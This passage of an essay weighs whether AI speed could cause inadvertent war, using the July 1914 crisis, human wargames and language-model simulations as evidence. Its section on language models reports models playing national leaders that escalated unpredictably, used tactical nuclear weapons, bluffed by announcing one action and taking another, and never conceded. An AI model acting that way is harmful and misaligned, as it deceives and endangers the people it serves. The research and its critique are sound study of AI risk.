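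Johnson therefore takes some of the lesson of 1914 from Schelling and Van Evera, and Altmann and Sauer probably take it one step less directly. An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defence, also starts from Schelling's ideas about crisis stability and discusses how AI might change them. Disproving the war-by-timetable account would not refute any of these arguments, but the July crisis can't be counted as evidence for them either, because none of these writers examines what happened in it.

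Other writers do use 1914 directly. O'Hanlon draws a lesson about overconfidence from it, and Francis Gavin discusses the July crisis at length in *Crisis Instability and Preemption*, a chapter in a book about cyber conflict.

In *Diplomacy* (1994), Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, called the alliances and mobilization plans of 1914 a "military doomsday machine". Much later he wrote about AI, including a book with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. In a 2023 interview with The Economist, he loosely connected the two subjects. He compared relations between the United States and China to the situation before the First World War, and thought the progress of AI left the two countries only five to ten years to find a way to get along. The comparison was about how little either government could concede to the other, rather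 than the military machinery described in *Diplomacy*.

### People playing leaders

A wargame gives some support to the claim that speed causes escalation. Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues describe it in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, which RAND published in 2020. The players in its invented conflict had AI and autonomous systems and could choose how much autonomy to give them. Wong and colleagues report that the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation.

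They also found that players changed the autonomy settings to signal resolve. A player might, for instance, let a weapon fire without approval. This is useful to know because most arguments about autonomous weapons assume that militaries will delegate decisions only to gain speed. Signaling this way is also dangerous, since the new setting changes what the weapon will do even if the enemy misses or ignores the signal. Wong and colleagues think machines will probably be worse than people at interpreting such signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate.

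A single wargame can show that something is possible, but not how likely it is. Even if only one game in twenty escalated, a researcher who ran a single game might happen to see it. This game also makes it hard to separate the effect of speed from the effect of the players' choices. A player who gives a weapon more autonomy makes it faster and also lets it do things that would otherwise need approval, and either change could cause the escalation that follows.

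In early 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran several crisis games to study how people would respond to uncertainty about a rival great power's use of AI. It ran them as a randomized trial, assigning players to conditions by chance so that differences in behaviour would be more likely to come from the conditions than from the players. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that different levels of AI capability had no observable effect on strategy. Players generally tried to combine several kinds of power, including diplomacy and economic pressure.

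This result is evidence against the worry, in both Johnson and the SIPRI volume, that beliefs about a rival's AI will themselves drive leaders to dangerous decisions. It is only weak evidence against Scharre, because the organizers varied the rival's level of AI, and a player can know that an enemy has fast weapons and still have plenty of time to discuss how to respond.

A study may also find no effect because it includes too few games. Suppose that players escalate in 30 per cent of games against a rival with little AI and in 60 per cent against a rival with a lot (these are not CSIS's figures). If researchers ran twenty games of each kind, a standard statistical test would miss the difference about half the time. Wargames need experienced players and take hours or days, so researchers can rarely run enough to detect anything but a very large effect.

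### Language models playing leaders

Language models can play many more war games than people can. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five models in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. In each game, eight imaginary countries, all run by the same model, chose from actions ranging from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes. They moved at the same time, once per simulated day, for fourteen days. Another model worked out the consequences, which all the countries learned before their next move.

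According to a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, all five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and some used nuclear weapons. The most aggressive and unpredictable model was the only one not trained with human feedback, a method in which people rate a model's answers so that it learns to give better ones. This suggests that training affects how readily a model escalates. But a model without that training mostly continues whatever text it receives, so a military would have little reason to give one any authority.

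The five models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest. Kenneth Payne of King's College London used newer ones in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), whose title refers to Schelling's book. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model announced its intended action and separately chose its actual one, so it could bluff. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear attacks were rare, but no model ever chose to give in, even when losing.

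Payne's most relevant result is that GPT-5.2 was restrained in games with no fixed end but became much more aggressive in games with a known deadline. The deadline limited the number of turns left, but the model had as long as it needed for each move. Its behaviour therefore resembles that of a leader who thinks an opportunity is about to disappear, as some German leaders did in 1914 when they looked at Russia's plans for its army, rather than that of an officer with three minutes to judge a radar warning.

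The same limit applies to the simulation by Rivera and colleagues. Each turn represented a day, and no country had to reply within seconds or lost its chance to reply by being too slow. Both studies measure how readily a model escalates when it has time to choose.

The earlier simple model of flash war shows why the difference matters. Faster replies made the fighting far worse only when *g*, the strength of each reply relative to the attack before it, was above 1. When *g* was below 1, they only ended the fighting sooner. Payne's games and those of Rivera and colleagues give information about *g* but not about the time between replies.

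To learn about speed, a researcher would need to vary both the players' instructions and the time between moves. One way would be to run the same crisis with all four combinations of cautious or aggressive instructions and long or short intervals. A researcher who tested only cautious players might conclude that speed was harmless, while one who tested only aggressive players might conclude that it was the whole problem. The study would also need to include people who could step in, and measure how long they took, so that the machines' speed could be compared with theirs.

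### From a game to a government

Players know that a nuclear war in a game kills no one, so they may take risks that they would never take in a real crisis. They may also avoid nuclear weapons to look responsible in front of colleagues. Designers need the game to produce decisions worth studying in the time available, so they usually begin with a serious crisis and offer plenty of military options. The share of games that end in war is therefore a poor estimate of the share of real crises that would.

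A language model adds other problems. It has no country to lose, and its choices may depend on how the researcher words the instructions or which actions are on the list it chooses from. Running the same model a hundred times is more like asking one person the same question a hundred times than like asking a hundred governments. The repeated runs show more precisely how that model behaves under those instructions, but the next version may behave differently.

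Such tests are better evidence about an AI system that a military plans to use. If a model often recommends nuclear strikes in simulations, officers have a good reason not to take its advice in a crisis. Even then, the outcome depends on how people respond to the advice. Rivera and colleagues' models acted without human oversight, whereas a government would probably begin by using a model as an adviser. Its officials might overrule the model or trust it too much. Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), expects psychology and organizational behaviour to matter more here than the technology.

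The July crisis illustrates how much a game leaves out when one player stands for a whole country. A simulation that records one decision per country per day would omit the Kaiser's attempt to redirect his army and the split in the British cabinet. It would show Russia mobilizing on 30 July, but not that the tsar had changed his mind twice.

Some of these faults are easier to fix than others. In War on the Rocks, League and Dawson (2026) argue for "analytic" wargames, designed like scientific experiments, with controlled conditions and enough repetitions to test a specific hypothesis. They want these games to include AI systems, because militaries will use them in real decisions, but say that researchers must first calibrate the AI players. More repetitions would fix the problem of relying on a single game. Calibration is harder because researchers need real behaviour to compare the players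 with, and there is no record of a crisis between nuclear powers in which both sides relied on autonomous weapons.

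## Did mobilization plans take the decision from leaders?

The July crisis, by contrast, left an enormous record. Herwig (2011), in *"Military Doomsday Machine"?*, thinks historians have the documents they need for every country except Serbia. Historians can use these records to check whether political leaders lost control to their own military machinery, the claim that gives the comparison with automated war most of its force.

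David Lloyd George, who had sat in the British cabinet in 1914, gave an early version of the story that leaders did not choose the war. He said in 1920 that nobody at the head of affairs had "quite meant war" and that they had "staggered and stumbled" into it. Tuchman's "pull of military schedules" is a later version. Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues debate the story at length in *New Light on 1914?* (2017). Marc Trachtenberg, a historian who has written about the mobilizations since 1990, remarks that it always appealed to people because it freed the politicians of every country from blame.

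Mobilization plans took the decision from leaders only if three claims are all true: that mobilization meant war, that leaders did not know this, and that they would have stopped if they could. A leader who knows that mobilizing will bring war, and mobilizes anyway, has decided on war. And if leaders did not want to stop, it hardly matters whether the train schedules made stopping impossible.

### Whether mobilization meant war

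Germany's mobilization plan very nearly took the decision from its leaders, because it included attacks on Luxembourg and Liège in the first days. Austria-Hungary's leaders still had a choice. They declared war on 28 July, although their army could not begin operations against Serbia until about 12 August. Conrad, the chief of staff, wanted to wait until then to declare war, but Berchtold, the foreign minister, insisted on an early declaration to satisfy Germany and an impatient press. He also hoped that two weeks of pressure might make Serbia submit.

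In *The role of necessary conditions in the outbreak of World War I*, the political scientist Jack Levy notes that Austrian leaders, unlike German ones, did not think mobilization necessarily led to war. He also argues that mobilizing early hurt their army. Conrad's plan set aside thirty divisions for Russia and ten for Serbia. Twelve more could go to either front but could not easily switch once they had set off. Conrad said he needed to know by the fifth day of mobilization whether Russia would fight. The limits of rail transport therefore gave Austria-Hungary a reason to mobilize as late as possible, but the government mobilized early for political reasons.

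Conrad sent the twelve divisions towards Serbia, and many of their men reached the Russian front late. This is the clearest case in 1914 of a general being unable to turn his trains round. The delay left Austria-Hungary weaker against Russia but did not cause the war with Russia.

Russia could in principle mobilize and wait. Nicholas promised Wilhelm that Russian troops would do nothing provocative while talks with Austria-Hungary continued. But each day of Russian preparation reduced the head start that the German plan relied on. Trachtenberg explains that if the Germans had waited, they would have had to divide their army between two fronts and give up hope of a decisive victory in the west. Moltke thought this would be disastrous, but waiting was still an alternative to attacking.

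Russian mobilization thus led to war mainly because of what the German plan required, and governments had reasons for wanting such plans. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *1914 Revisited* (1986) that the powers planned to attack largely because they had allies to protect. Russia, for example, could not have relieved France by keeping its army behind its own frontier. David Stevenson's *War by Timetable?* (1999) traces the prewar railway competition, which gave German planners reason to fear that their plan would soon stop working. Both articles place the important choices well before July 1914.

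Germany's conduct in the crisis shows that waiting was possible. On 28 July Moltke wrote that the military situation was becoming "from day to day more unfavorable", and he and the war minister, Erich von Falkenhayn, pressed for action. Bethmann Hollweg, the chancellor, made them wait until Russia had ordered general mobilization. He wanted Russia to look like the aggressor, so that Britain would stay out and the Social Democrats at home would support the war. The German historian Fritz Fischer saw the generals' impatience as eagerness to start fighting. Trachtenberg sees it mostly as a reaction to what they were learning about Russian preparations. On either reading, the chancellor accepted the military disadvantage of delay for a political gain.

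### What leaders knew

Leaders were certainly ignorant of much of the military planning. Berchtold at first wanted to attack Serbia without mobilizing, and was distressed to learn from Conrad on 6 July that an invasion could not begin until two weeks after mobilization. Bethmann Hollweg seems to have heard about the plan to seize Liège only at the end of July. Civilian ministers in most countries also kept their treaties from the military. Herwig gives the example of Italy's chief of staff, who did not know what his country had promised its allies. As late as April 1914 he offered Austria-Hungary Italian troops for a war against Russia and Serbia.

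Even a minister who knew none of this could know that Germany would probably fight if Russia mobilized its whole army. In *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990–91), Trachtenberg argued that the leaders in Berlin and St Petersburg did know it. On 29 July Bethmann Hollweg warned the Russian government that if it continued its preparations, Germany would have to mobilize, and that a European war could then hardly be prevented.

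The Russians' secrecy also suggests that they understood the danger. A Russian document of November 1912 had recommended "clever diplomatic negotiations" to lull the enemy while the army got ready. On 29 July Sergei Sazonov, the foreign minister, falsely assured the German ambassador that Russia was taking no steps against Germany. The next day the French urged the Russians to say that they were slowing their preparations in the interest of peace, while continuing them. Trachtenberg reasons that if the measures had carried no risk, Russia could have taken them openly.

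Secrecy shows that Russian leaders knew they were taking a risk, but not that they knew war would follow. They may have hoped that Germany would back down. General Sergei Dobrorolsky, who ran the Russian army's mobilization section, wrote that after ministers met on 24 July the war was "already a decided thing". But he published this in 1923, when he knew what had happened, and Trachtenberg thinks it perhaps too extreme. Even Bethmann Hollweg wrote in one telegram that Russia's partial mobilization was "far from meaning war".

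The more serious misjudgement was about Britain. Levy argues that Wilhelm, Bethmann Hollweg and the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, based their whole policy on the belief that Britain would stay out, at least until it was too late to save France. He considers this belief necessary for the war, because without it Germany would not have given Austria-Hungary the blank cheque.

Germany's civilian leaders were wrong to believe that Britain would stay out of the war, but the belief was not absurd. Neither the French and Russian leaders nor Grey himself knew what Britain would do. About three-quarters of the Liberal cabinet opposed entering a war, and on 27 July five ministers said they would resign if it decided to defend France. Moltke did expect Britain to fight. The civilians had misread British politics, and knowing more about railways would not have corrected that mistake.

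### Two orders reversed

Monarchs stopped their own armies twice in four days. On 29 July Nicholas approved an order for general mobilization. That evening, as officials were preparing to telegraph it across the empire, he received an appeal from Wilhelm and cancelled the order by telephone, allowing mobilization only against Austria-Hungary. On the 30th his generals asked him to restore the full order, and he refused. Sazonov then went to see him and persuaded him after arguing for about an hour. The chief of staff, Nikolai Ianushkevich, had said he would smash his telephone once he had the order, so that nobody could call to cancel it again.

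If the general had thought mobilization was unstoppable, he would have had no need to smash his telephone. Nicholas's officers believed he was making a terrible mistake, but they obeyed him for most of a day.

Nicholas found it easy to stop the order because few of the trains it required had moved. The episode is therefore weak evidence about whether he could have halted the army three or four days later, with reservists spread along the railways, which was the case that worried Schelling. It does support a weaker form of lock-in, because Nicholas wanted something between doing nothing and threatening Germany, and his planners had not prepared it. As Schelling noted, the partial mobilization he chose would have interfered with a full one.

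On 1 August, just after Wilhelm had signed the German mobilization order, Prince Lichnowsky, his ambassador in London, reported that Grey had offered to keep Britain neutral and guarantee French neutrality if Germany did not attack France. Wilhelm was delighted and said, "We simply march the whole of our army to the East". Bethmann Hollweg eagerly agreed.

Moltke protested that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men, and that trying would produce a disorderly crowd without supplies. Wilhelm overruled him and ordered the division about to enter Luxembourg to stay where it was. A small detachment had already crossed the border and had to come back. By Moltke's later account, Wilhelm did agree that the trains would go on carrying the army west as planned and could move it east afterwards. Late that night Wilhelm learned that Lichnowsky had misunderstood Grey, and he told Moltke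 to do as he liked.

On the evening before the first day of mobilization, the Kaiser could still prevent the attack that opened the German plan, but he could not send the army somewhere else at a few hours' notice. Hermann von Staab, a railway officer on the General Staff, disputed the second point, and after the war he published a book to show that the railways could have moved much of the army east. He was defending his colleagues' reputation, as Moltke was defending his own. But Moltke had cancelled the eastern plan in 1913. If the staff had kept it up to date, Moltke could have given the Kaiser a timetable instead of protesting.

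Redirecting an assembled army was close to impossible, but halting an attack or holding the army at the frontier was not. Wilhelm's halt lasted a few hours, so it does not show how long Germany could have held its army back while French and Russian forces grew. It is also poor evidence that he wanted peace, because Germany declared war on Russia that same evening and he welcomed Grey's supposed offer as a chance to fight Russia alone.

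### Whether they would have stopped

Levy approaches this question by asking how each government would have ranked four possible outcomes. In a negotiated peace, Serbia would make large concessions but keep its independence. In a local war, Austria-Hungary would fight Serbia alone. A continental war would bring in Germany, Russia and France, and a world war would add Britain. He sets out how three interpretations rank the outcomes for Germany:

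| Interpretation | Germany's preferences, best first |
|---|---|
| Inadvertent war | Negotiated peace, local war, continental war, world war (or the same with the first two swapped) |
| Fischer | Continental war, local war, negotiated peace, world war |
| Levy | Local war, continental war, negotiated peace, world war |

In all of these accounts, a world war was the outcome German leaders wanted least. The accounts differ over whether those leaders preferred a negotiated peace or a continental war. If they preferred peace, they had every reason to stop when Russia mobilized, so something must have prevented them. A preference for continental war would have given them no strong reason to stop until they expected Britain to join in.

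Levy's ranking explains how people who dreaded a world war could still take steps that led to one. Suppose German leaders value a local war at 100, a continental war at 60, a negotiated peace at 40 and a world war at 0 (the numbers are illustrative, not Levy's). If they think backing Austria-Hungary has a 50 per cent chance of leading to a local war, 30 per cent to a continental war and 20 per cent to a world war, the gamble is worth 68, and they will prefer it to a negotiated peace. If they instead put the chances at 10, 20 and 70 per cent, the gamble is worth only 22, and they should negotiate, even though their preferences among the four outcomes have not changed.

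On 29 July Grey warned Lichnowsky that Britain could not stand aside if France were involved. Just before three the next morning, Bethmann Hollweg told Vienna that Germany would not let itself be drawn "wantonly into a world conflagration". He urged the Austrians to accept mediation and the "Halt in Belgrade" plan, under which their army would occupy the Serbian capital and stop there while the powers negotiated.

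Trachtenberg thinks that news of Russia's partial mobilization changed Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg's mind, while Levy thinks it was the British warning. Levy points out that Bethmann Hollweg's tone changed much more sharply after the news from London, and that only then did he stop worrying about making Russia look guilty and hint at abandoning his ally. Levy's reading of the telegrams is more convincing, although the two pieces of news came so close together that their effects are hard to separate. Dale Copeland believes that Bethmann Hollweg was set on war and dismisses the whole episode as a charade.

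If the reversal was genuine, it was late and half-hearted. Wilhelm had thought of the Halt-in-Belgrade plan himself, after reading Serbia's conciliatory reply and deciding that "every cause for war has vanished". His proposal was ready early on 28 July, before Austria-Hungary declared war, but Bethmann Hollweg held it back for twelve hours and made changes that weakened it. On the 30th, Bethmann pressed Vienna to accept mediation while Moltke urged Conrad to mobilize. The conflicting messages led Austro-Hungarian leaders to ask who ruled in Berlin.

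Berchtold did not want to stop at Belgrade. He thought occupying the city would be "mere tinsel", because the Serbian army would survive and Serbia would provoke another crisis in two or three years. Having declared war, he also feared that stopping would damage credibility abroad and break up a coalition at home that had taken weeks to build. Public commitments, like railway mobilization schedules, can make it hard for a government to change course.

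Levy believes that an explicit German threat to abandon Austria-Hungary would probably have made Vienna give way even on 30 July, at least for a time. But that evening Bethmann Hollweg stopped pressing Vienna, after fresh reports that Russia was about to begin general mobilization. This sequence is the best evidence for the view that military moves took the decision from leaders. Trachtenberg describes as "largely correct" the argument that the Russian order cut short negotiations that would normally have led to an agreement.

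He also gives a reason not to take this argument too far, which is that the negotiations began in earnest only because armies were preparing to fight. Russian preparations convinced German leaders that Russia was not bluffing, which gave them a reason to compromise. The same preparations could also convince them that Russia would always be hostile and that Germany should fight before Russia grew stronger. The threat of war may have been necessary for serious negotiation, but it also created a danger that somebody would decide to fight, so it is misleading to treat mobilization as an outside interruption of peaceful talks.

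### The dispute over intent

Before 1961 many scholars blamed the war on the alliance system, arms races and railway timetables, according to *Russian War Guilt* in the Claremont Review of Books. Fritz Fischer upset this view that year with a book on Germany's war aims. He and his followers argued that German leaders wanted a continental war before Russia finished rearming in about 1917, partly because victory would strengthen the ruling elite at home. In his account, they welcomed Russia's mobilization as a pretext and would have gone to war without it.

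Some of Fischer's evidence comes from a meeting on 8 December 1912 at which Wilhelm discussed war with his generals and admirals. Moltke said "war the sooner the better", according to an admiral's diary that John Röhl found in its original form. Levy, Mulligan and colleagues (2014) also discuss the meeting in *Beginning the Great War*. Röhl thinks that German leaders carried out a "carefully-laid but disastrously miscalculated plan" in 1914, but he no longer reads the meeting as Fischer did. He now thinks that Germany had already agreed to support Austria-Hungary in a war with Russia, and that the meeting marked a retreat after Britain warned that it would not let France be crushed.

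Thomas Otte replies that Germany made no systematic preparations for war after the meeting and did not coordinate its plans with Austria-Hungary. He says the Germans miscalculated in 1914 because they had no plan at all, and he calls their diplomacy "reckless beyond belief". The lack of preparation counts heavily against the idea that Germany planned the war eighteen months ahead, but less against the idea that its leaders saw an opportunity in July 1914 and took it.

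Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) spreads responsibility more widely. Clark stresses the threat that Serbian nationalism posed to Austria-Hungary and the danger that Russia's secret measures of 24 and 25 July added. His argument is about decisions in several capitals, although his title suggests an accident. Trachtenberg, who shares much of this view, finds that French and Russian leaders talked about war in much the same way as German ones. In the last days of July, the second-ranking officer in the French army wrote that France would "never find a better occasion". On 6 August, the French president, Raymond Poincaré, feared that Germany might accept an American offer to mediate, because a peace without victory would leave Germany as strong as before.

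Copeland and the historian Stephen Schuker object that the resemblance is superficial. Copeland argues that France and Russia would have preferred to keep the existing situation or reach a settlement, and mobilized because they believed, correctly, that Germany was about to attack. Schuker adds that the talk of fighting early in France and Russia came mostly from soldiers, who had little power there. Poincaré's remark is a problem for their argument because he was not a soldier, but he made it after Germany had invaded Belgium and declared war on France. It is therefore better evidence of what he wanted from the war than of whether he had wanted war in July.

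Levy takes a position between Fischer and those who see the war as an accident. He argues that leaders in Vienna and Berlin hoped for a local war and thought that quick action and German threats might keep Russia out. They knew that this might fail, but preferred a continental war to leaving Serbia as it was. William Mulligan adds that Austro-Hungarian ministers gave surprisingly little thought to the rest of Europe. Levy's account fits the evidence best. It explains why Bethmann Hollweg encouraged Vienna for three weeks and then panicked, which is hard to understand if he wanted a general war or had not thought one possible.

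The majority view may not last. Williamson (2014) reports in *July 1914 revisited and revised* that belief in full German responsibility is eroding, though Germany remains central to any explanation. 1914-1918-Online describes a century of debate in which no consensus has lasted long. In *The Outbreak of the First World War*, Levy and Vasquez quote the historian Paul Kennedy's warning that there is so much data on 1914 that strategists can find support for any hypothesis they already hold.

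We can judge the role of the railways without settling the dispute, because in all the main accounts, people made the decision. Fischer sees mobilization as an excuse, Clark sees Russia's early measures as a dangerous choice, and Levy counts the plans among the pressures that increasingly limited leaders' options.

### How much of lock-in survives

Herwig rejects the war-by-timetable account as "specious". He says that a group of perhaps five to ten people in each country decided on war, and that the generals' demands had no effect until the politicians agreed. Conrad, for example, had asked for war year after year, and his government had refused.

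Mobilization plans alone cannot explain why governments went to war in 1914. Europe also had such plans in the crises of 1908–09 and 1912–13, and each time governments stopped short of a general war. But Herwig's argument does not settle how much choice the politicians had. A minister may have formal authority over an order and still sign it because his staff has left him no better option. The plans also differed between crises, since before 1913 Germany could have sent its main army east.

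Levy concluded that leaders in 1914 had "some room to maneuver, but not much", and that this room shrank as the crisis went on. Military plans were part of the reason, because they removed options that leaders turned out to want, such as a Russian mobilization that did not threaten Germany or a German war that did not begin with an attack on France. The plans also meant that each government had to weigh another day of diplomacy against a worse position if diplomacy failed. Lock-in was real in the sense that the plans increased what leaders thought they would lose by waiting, as in Schelling's theory, but leaders could still decide to accept that loss.

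Robert Jervis, who introduces the 2017 debate, used to teach his students a game in which two players do badly because neither can safely trust the other. Students sometimes asked, "Who put the people in this situation?" In 1914 the governments had largely put themselves there. Moltke cancelled a plan, the Russian staff failed to prepare one, and ministers did not ask about either plan until they needed it.

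The term "inadvertent war" describes the war's scale better than its outbreak. Germany's civilian leaders did not expect Britain to enter the war at the start, and would probably have restrained Austria-Hungary if they had expected it. But they backed Austria-Hungary knowing that Russia and France might fight.

This evidence supports warnings about what militaries build before a crisis more than fears that AI will seize a decision during one. A government that designs its forces around one automated response could leave its leaders in Wilhelm's position on 1 August, free to give any order but with only one plan ready. Leaders can reduce that danger by asking in peacetime which orders their forces could carry out, and by paying to keep alternatives up to date. In 1914 a general had to talk of smashing his telephone to avoid receiving a new order, whereas an engineer can build a weapon that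 accepts no orders after launch. Scharre's fear of such weapons may be justified, but the July crisis offers much less help in judging it, because the monarchs who changed their minds had officers who obeyed them.

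## How much time leaders had in 1914

A leader's power to stop an army is of little use without time to decide whether to use it. One common explanation of the July crisis is that telegrams and ultimatums arrived faster than diplomats could consider them. If so, the crisis was an early and much slower example of what Scharre fears from machines.

### Thirty-seven days

The crisis lasted 37 days, from the assassination to Britain's entry into the war. About two-thirds of that time had passed before Austria-Hungary delivered its ultimatum to Serbia and most governments learned what they faced.

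Leaders in Vienna and Berlin had used the first 25 days to plan in secret. They hid their plans even from their ally Italy, apart from some indiscretions by a German ambassador, according to 1914-1918-Online. In London, Sir Arthur Nicolson, the senior official at the Foreign Office, doubted that Austria would do anything serious and expected that "the storm will blow over" (quoted in Holsti, 1965, *The 1914 Case*).

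Leaders had little time left after the ultimatum, but others have managed with as little. Thirteen days passed from the ultimatum to Britain's declaration of war, counting the first and last days. The Cuban missile crisis also lasted thirteen days, by the count in the title of Robert Kennedy's memoir, and it ended peacefully even though each side had missiles that could reach the other within half an hour. President Kennedy spent nearly half of the thirteen days discussing the Soviet missiles privately with his advisers. In 1914, only the governments planning the ultimatum gained extra time from secrecy.

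Serbia had 48 hours to answer Austria-Hungary's ultimatum, enough time to write a skilful reply that the historian Christopher Clark calls a "masterpiece of diplomatic equivocation". The Austrian army needed more than two weeks to get ready, so railway timetables did not require such a short deadline, and two or three more days would have made little difference. The deadline mainly left the other powers little time to intervene. Russian ministers wanted Vienna to extend it, but Vienna refused. The Austrian envoy in Belgrade had orders to break off relations whatever the Serbs answered, so more time would have helped only if somebody had used it to change minds in Vienna or Berlin.

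Germany's deadlines depended more on its military plans. At about midnight on 31 July, Germany gave Russia twelve hours to cancel its mobilization, and at seven in the evening on 2 August it gave Belgium twelve hours to let the German army through. Žukas (2026), in *Cousins on the Brink*, puts the end of Russia's deadline at eleven in the morning, while the Kaiser put it at noon. These are probably the same moment, because clocks in St Petersburg were about an hour ahead of Berlin's. France had until four on the afternoon of 1 August to say whether it would stay neutral.

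Germany set Belgium's deadline to fit its schedule for seizing Liège by the fourth day of mobilization. But Moltke had drafted the demand on 26 July, a week before the Germans delivered it and gave the Belgians one night to consider it. The Belgian government refused, and another day would probably not have changed its answer.

Against Russia, the plan required Germany to start mobilizing soon, before it lost its head start. It did not require war with Russia by any particular hour, because most of the German army was going west first. Nothing happened automatically when the deadline passed. Wilhelm signed the mobilization order late that afternoon, and Germany declared war on Russia in the evening.

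### Telegrams that crossed

Governments argued about these demands mainly by telegraph. An official drafted a message, and clerks used a codebook to turn it into groups of figures or letters. An operator sent these along a wire as electrical pulses in Morse code, the system described in Facing History & Ourselves' *A Last-Ditch Effort to Prevent a War*. Clerks at the receiving embassy decoded the message, and the ambassador took it to the foreign ministry. The pulses travelled almost instantly, but the work at each end could take hours, and longer when messages piled up.

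A government could send a message faster by leaving it uncoded, if it did not mind who read it. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia in an uncoded telegram written in French, as the news site Advance recounts in *The Telegram That Opened the Century's Slaughterhouse*. France's leaders were harder to reach because they were at sea until 29 July and depended on unreliable radio.

A rough calculation shows how tight the deadlines were. Suppose a message takes three hours to encode, send, decode and deliver, and a government needs three hours to agree on an answer. One question and its answer then take nine hours. Governments can complete five such exchanges in 48 hours but only one in twelve hours, which leaves three hours to decide what to do about the answer.

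The best-known messages to cross on the way were between Wilhelm and Nicholas, cousins who signed themselves "Willy" and "Nicky". In his first telegram, timed at 1 a.m. on 29 July in Historia's *The Willy-Nicky Telegrams*, Nicholas asked for help in preventing a war and warned that he would soon be under pressure to take drastic measures. In his own first telegram, which left Berlin at 1.45 a.m., Wilhelm offered to encourage Austria to reach an agreement with Russia. The notes to another edition, *The Willy-Nicky Telegrams* on Encyclopedia.com, confirm that the two crossed. Žukas treats the tsar's telegram as a reply to Wilhelm's, which the times make very unlikely.

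The crossed telegrams did little harm, because Wilhelm was offering roughly what Nicholas wanted. More serious confusion came later that day, when the German ambassador gave the Russians a much sterner message than Wilhelm's. Nicholas could not tell which to believe, and telegraphed at about 8.30 in the evening to ask about the difference. Slower telegrams would not have helped him, because the German government was sending conflicting messages.

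At 1 a.m. on 30 July, still without an answer, Nicholas wrote again. He said Russia had decided on its current military measures five days earlier, as a defence against Austria. This angered Wilhelm, who believed he had been mediating sincerely and now thought Russia had gained five days on him.

Two more telegrams crossed on 31 July. Wilhelm wrote that Russia could still prevent a catastrophe, while Nicholas wrote that halting his army's preparations was technically impossible.

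*Telegraph 1914 to Twitter 2014*, published on the technology website CircleID in 2014, says that the crossed telegrams caused mayhem and that "no one knew exactly what was going on". By 31 July, though, the two monarchs understood each other fairly well. Wilhelm wanted Russia to stop mobilizing, and Nicholas thought he could not. Bethmann Hollweg deliberately held back the Halt-in-Belgrade proposal, which may have been the delay that mattered most that week.

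### Did the telegraph outpace diplomacy?

In *The Culture of Time and Space 1880–1918*, the cultural historian Stephen Kern (1983) gives a broader version of the argument about speed. He describes how inventions such as the telephone and wireless telegraph changed the way people experienced time, and he devotes a chapter to the July crisis. He argues that diplomats were used to a slower pace and could not cope with so many messages arriving so fast. In his view, the telegraph and telephone contributed to the collapse of peace, though they might have helped preserve it.

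People at the time complained of overload. On 27 July Maurice Paléologue, the French ambassador in St Petersburg, wrote in his diary that telegrams and calls had overwhelmed him and "my head is spinning". Žukas quotes him, and cites David Paull Nickles's history of the telegraph in diplomacy for the view that the volume of messages made decisions harder and heightened emotions.

The telegraph also made short ultimatums practical. When a letter from Berlin to St Petersburg took days, ministers given twelve hours to answer a rival government's demand would have had to act without hearing from anyone abroad. With the telegraph, the government making the demand could claim that twelve hours was enough time, even if it was really too short.

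But governments had used the telegraph since the mid-nineteenth century, and many of the same diplomats had relied on it in the Balkan crises of 1912–13 without starting a general war. The telegraph could also help restrain leaders. Žukas reports that Nicholas cancelled general mobilization within twenty minutes of receiving Wilhelm's telegram on the evening of 29 July. If a courier had carried Wilhelm's message, it would have arrived long after the order had gone out.

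Kern also writes about a slower kind of time pressure. The First Things review *Cinema, Time, Space* quotes his contrast between Russia and an Austria-Hungary "convinced its time was running out". Conrad thought his country's chances had been good in 1908–09 and again in 1912–13, but in 1914, in a remark Holsti quotes, he said, "Now it is a sheer gamble." He was counting in years, so fewer telegrams would not have made him more patient.

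### What Holsti measured

Ole Holsti, a political scientist then at Stanford, looked for a more systematic test. He predicted that as stress grew in a crisis, leaders would treat time as more important to their decisions and think more about the immediate future than the distant one. He also made predictions about how leaders saw their options and exchanged messages.

Holsti took his evidence from published collections of Austro-Hungarian, British, French, German and Russian documents. Coders read the leaders' messages and picked out statements that treated time as a factor in a decision. On at least one measure, agreement between coders was 0.87, where 1 would be perfect.

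He then divided the crisis into twelve periods, each with about the same volume of documents. The early periods covered many days and the last ones were short, because governments wrote far more as war approached. He ranked the periods by how often leaders mentioned time, adjusting for differences in the amount of material, and compared the periods from 29 July onward with the earlier ones.

This kind of test depends only on rank order. Suppose six periods fall on each side of the dividing line and all six late ones rank highest. Chance alone would produce that result once in 924 tries. Twelve periods are therefore enough to detect a consistent change, but not to identify its cause.

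Holsti's most useful finding for the comparison with modern weapons is that, in the last week of the crisis, leaders increasingly believed that their enemies could cripple their ability to retaliate with one rapid blow, and intended to. No state in 1914 could do this. Holsti concluded that safety requires forces able to wait, but also leaders who think waiting is the better choice and believe that the other side thinks so too. Schelling's remedy of building forces that can survive an attack would therefore fail if frightened leaders did not believe in it.

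One difficulty with Holsti's study is that a leader may say time is short just to hurry somebody else. Holsti checked for this by looking at the most private documents, such as the Kaiser's notes in the margins of telegrams, and found much the same results. His prediction about overload is harder to test because he never settled how many messages were too many for a foreign ministry to handle, so counting telegrams can show only that traffic grew.

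Time would seem short in the last week of almost any crisis that ended in war, whether or not haste had caused the war. Holsti cites an opposing view from the sociologist Theodore Abel, who wrote in 1941 that governments decide to fight after careful calculation, long before the fighting begins. A researcher needs to look at crises that ended peacefully to choose between haste and early calculation as explanations.

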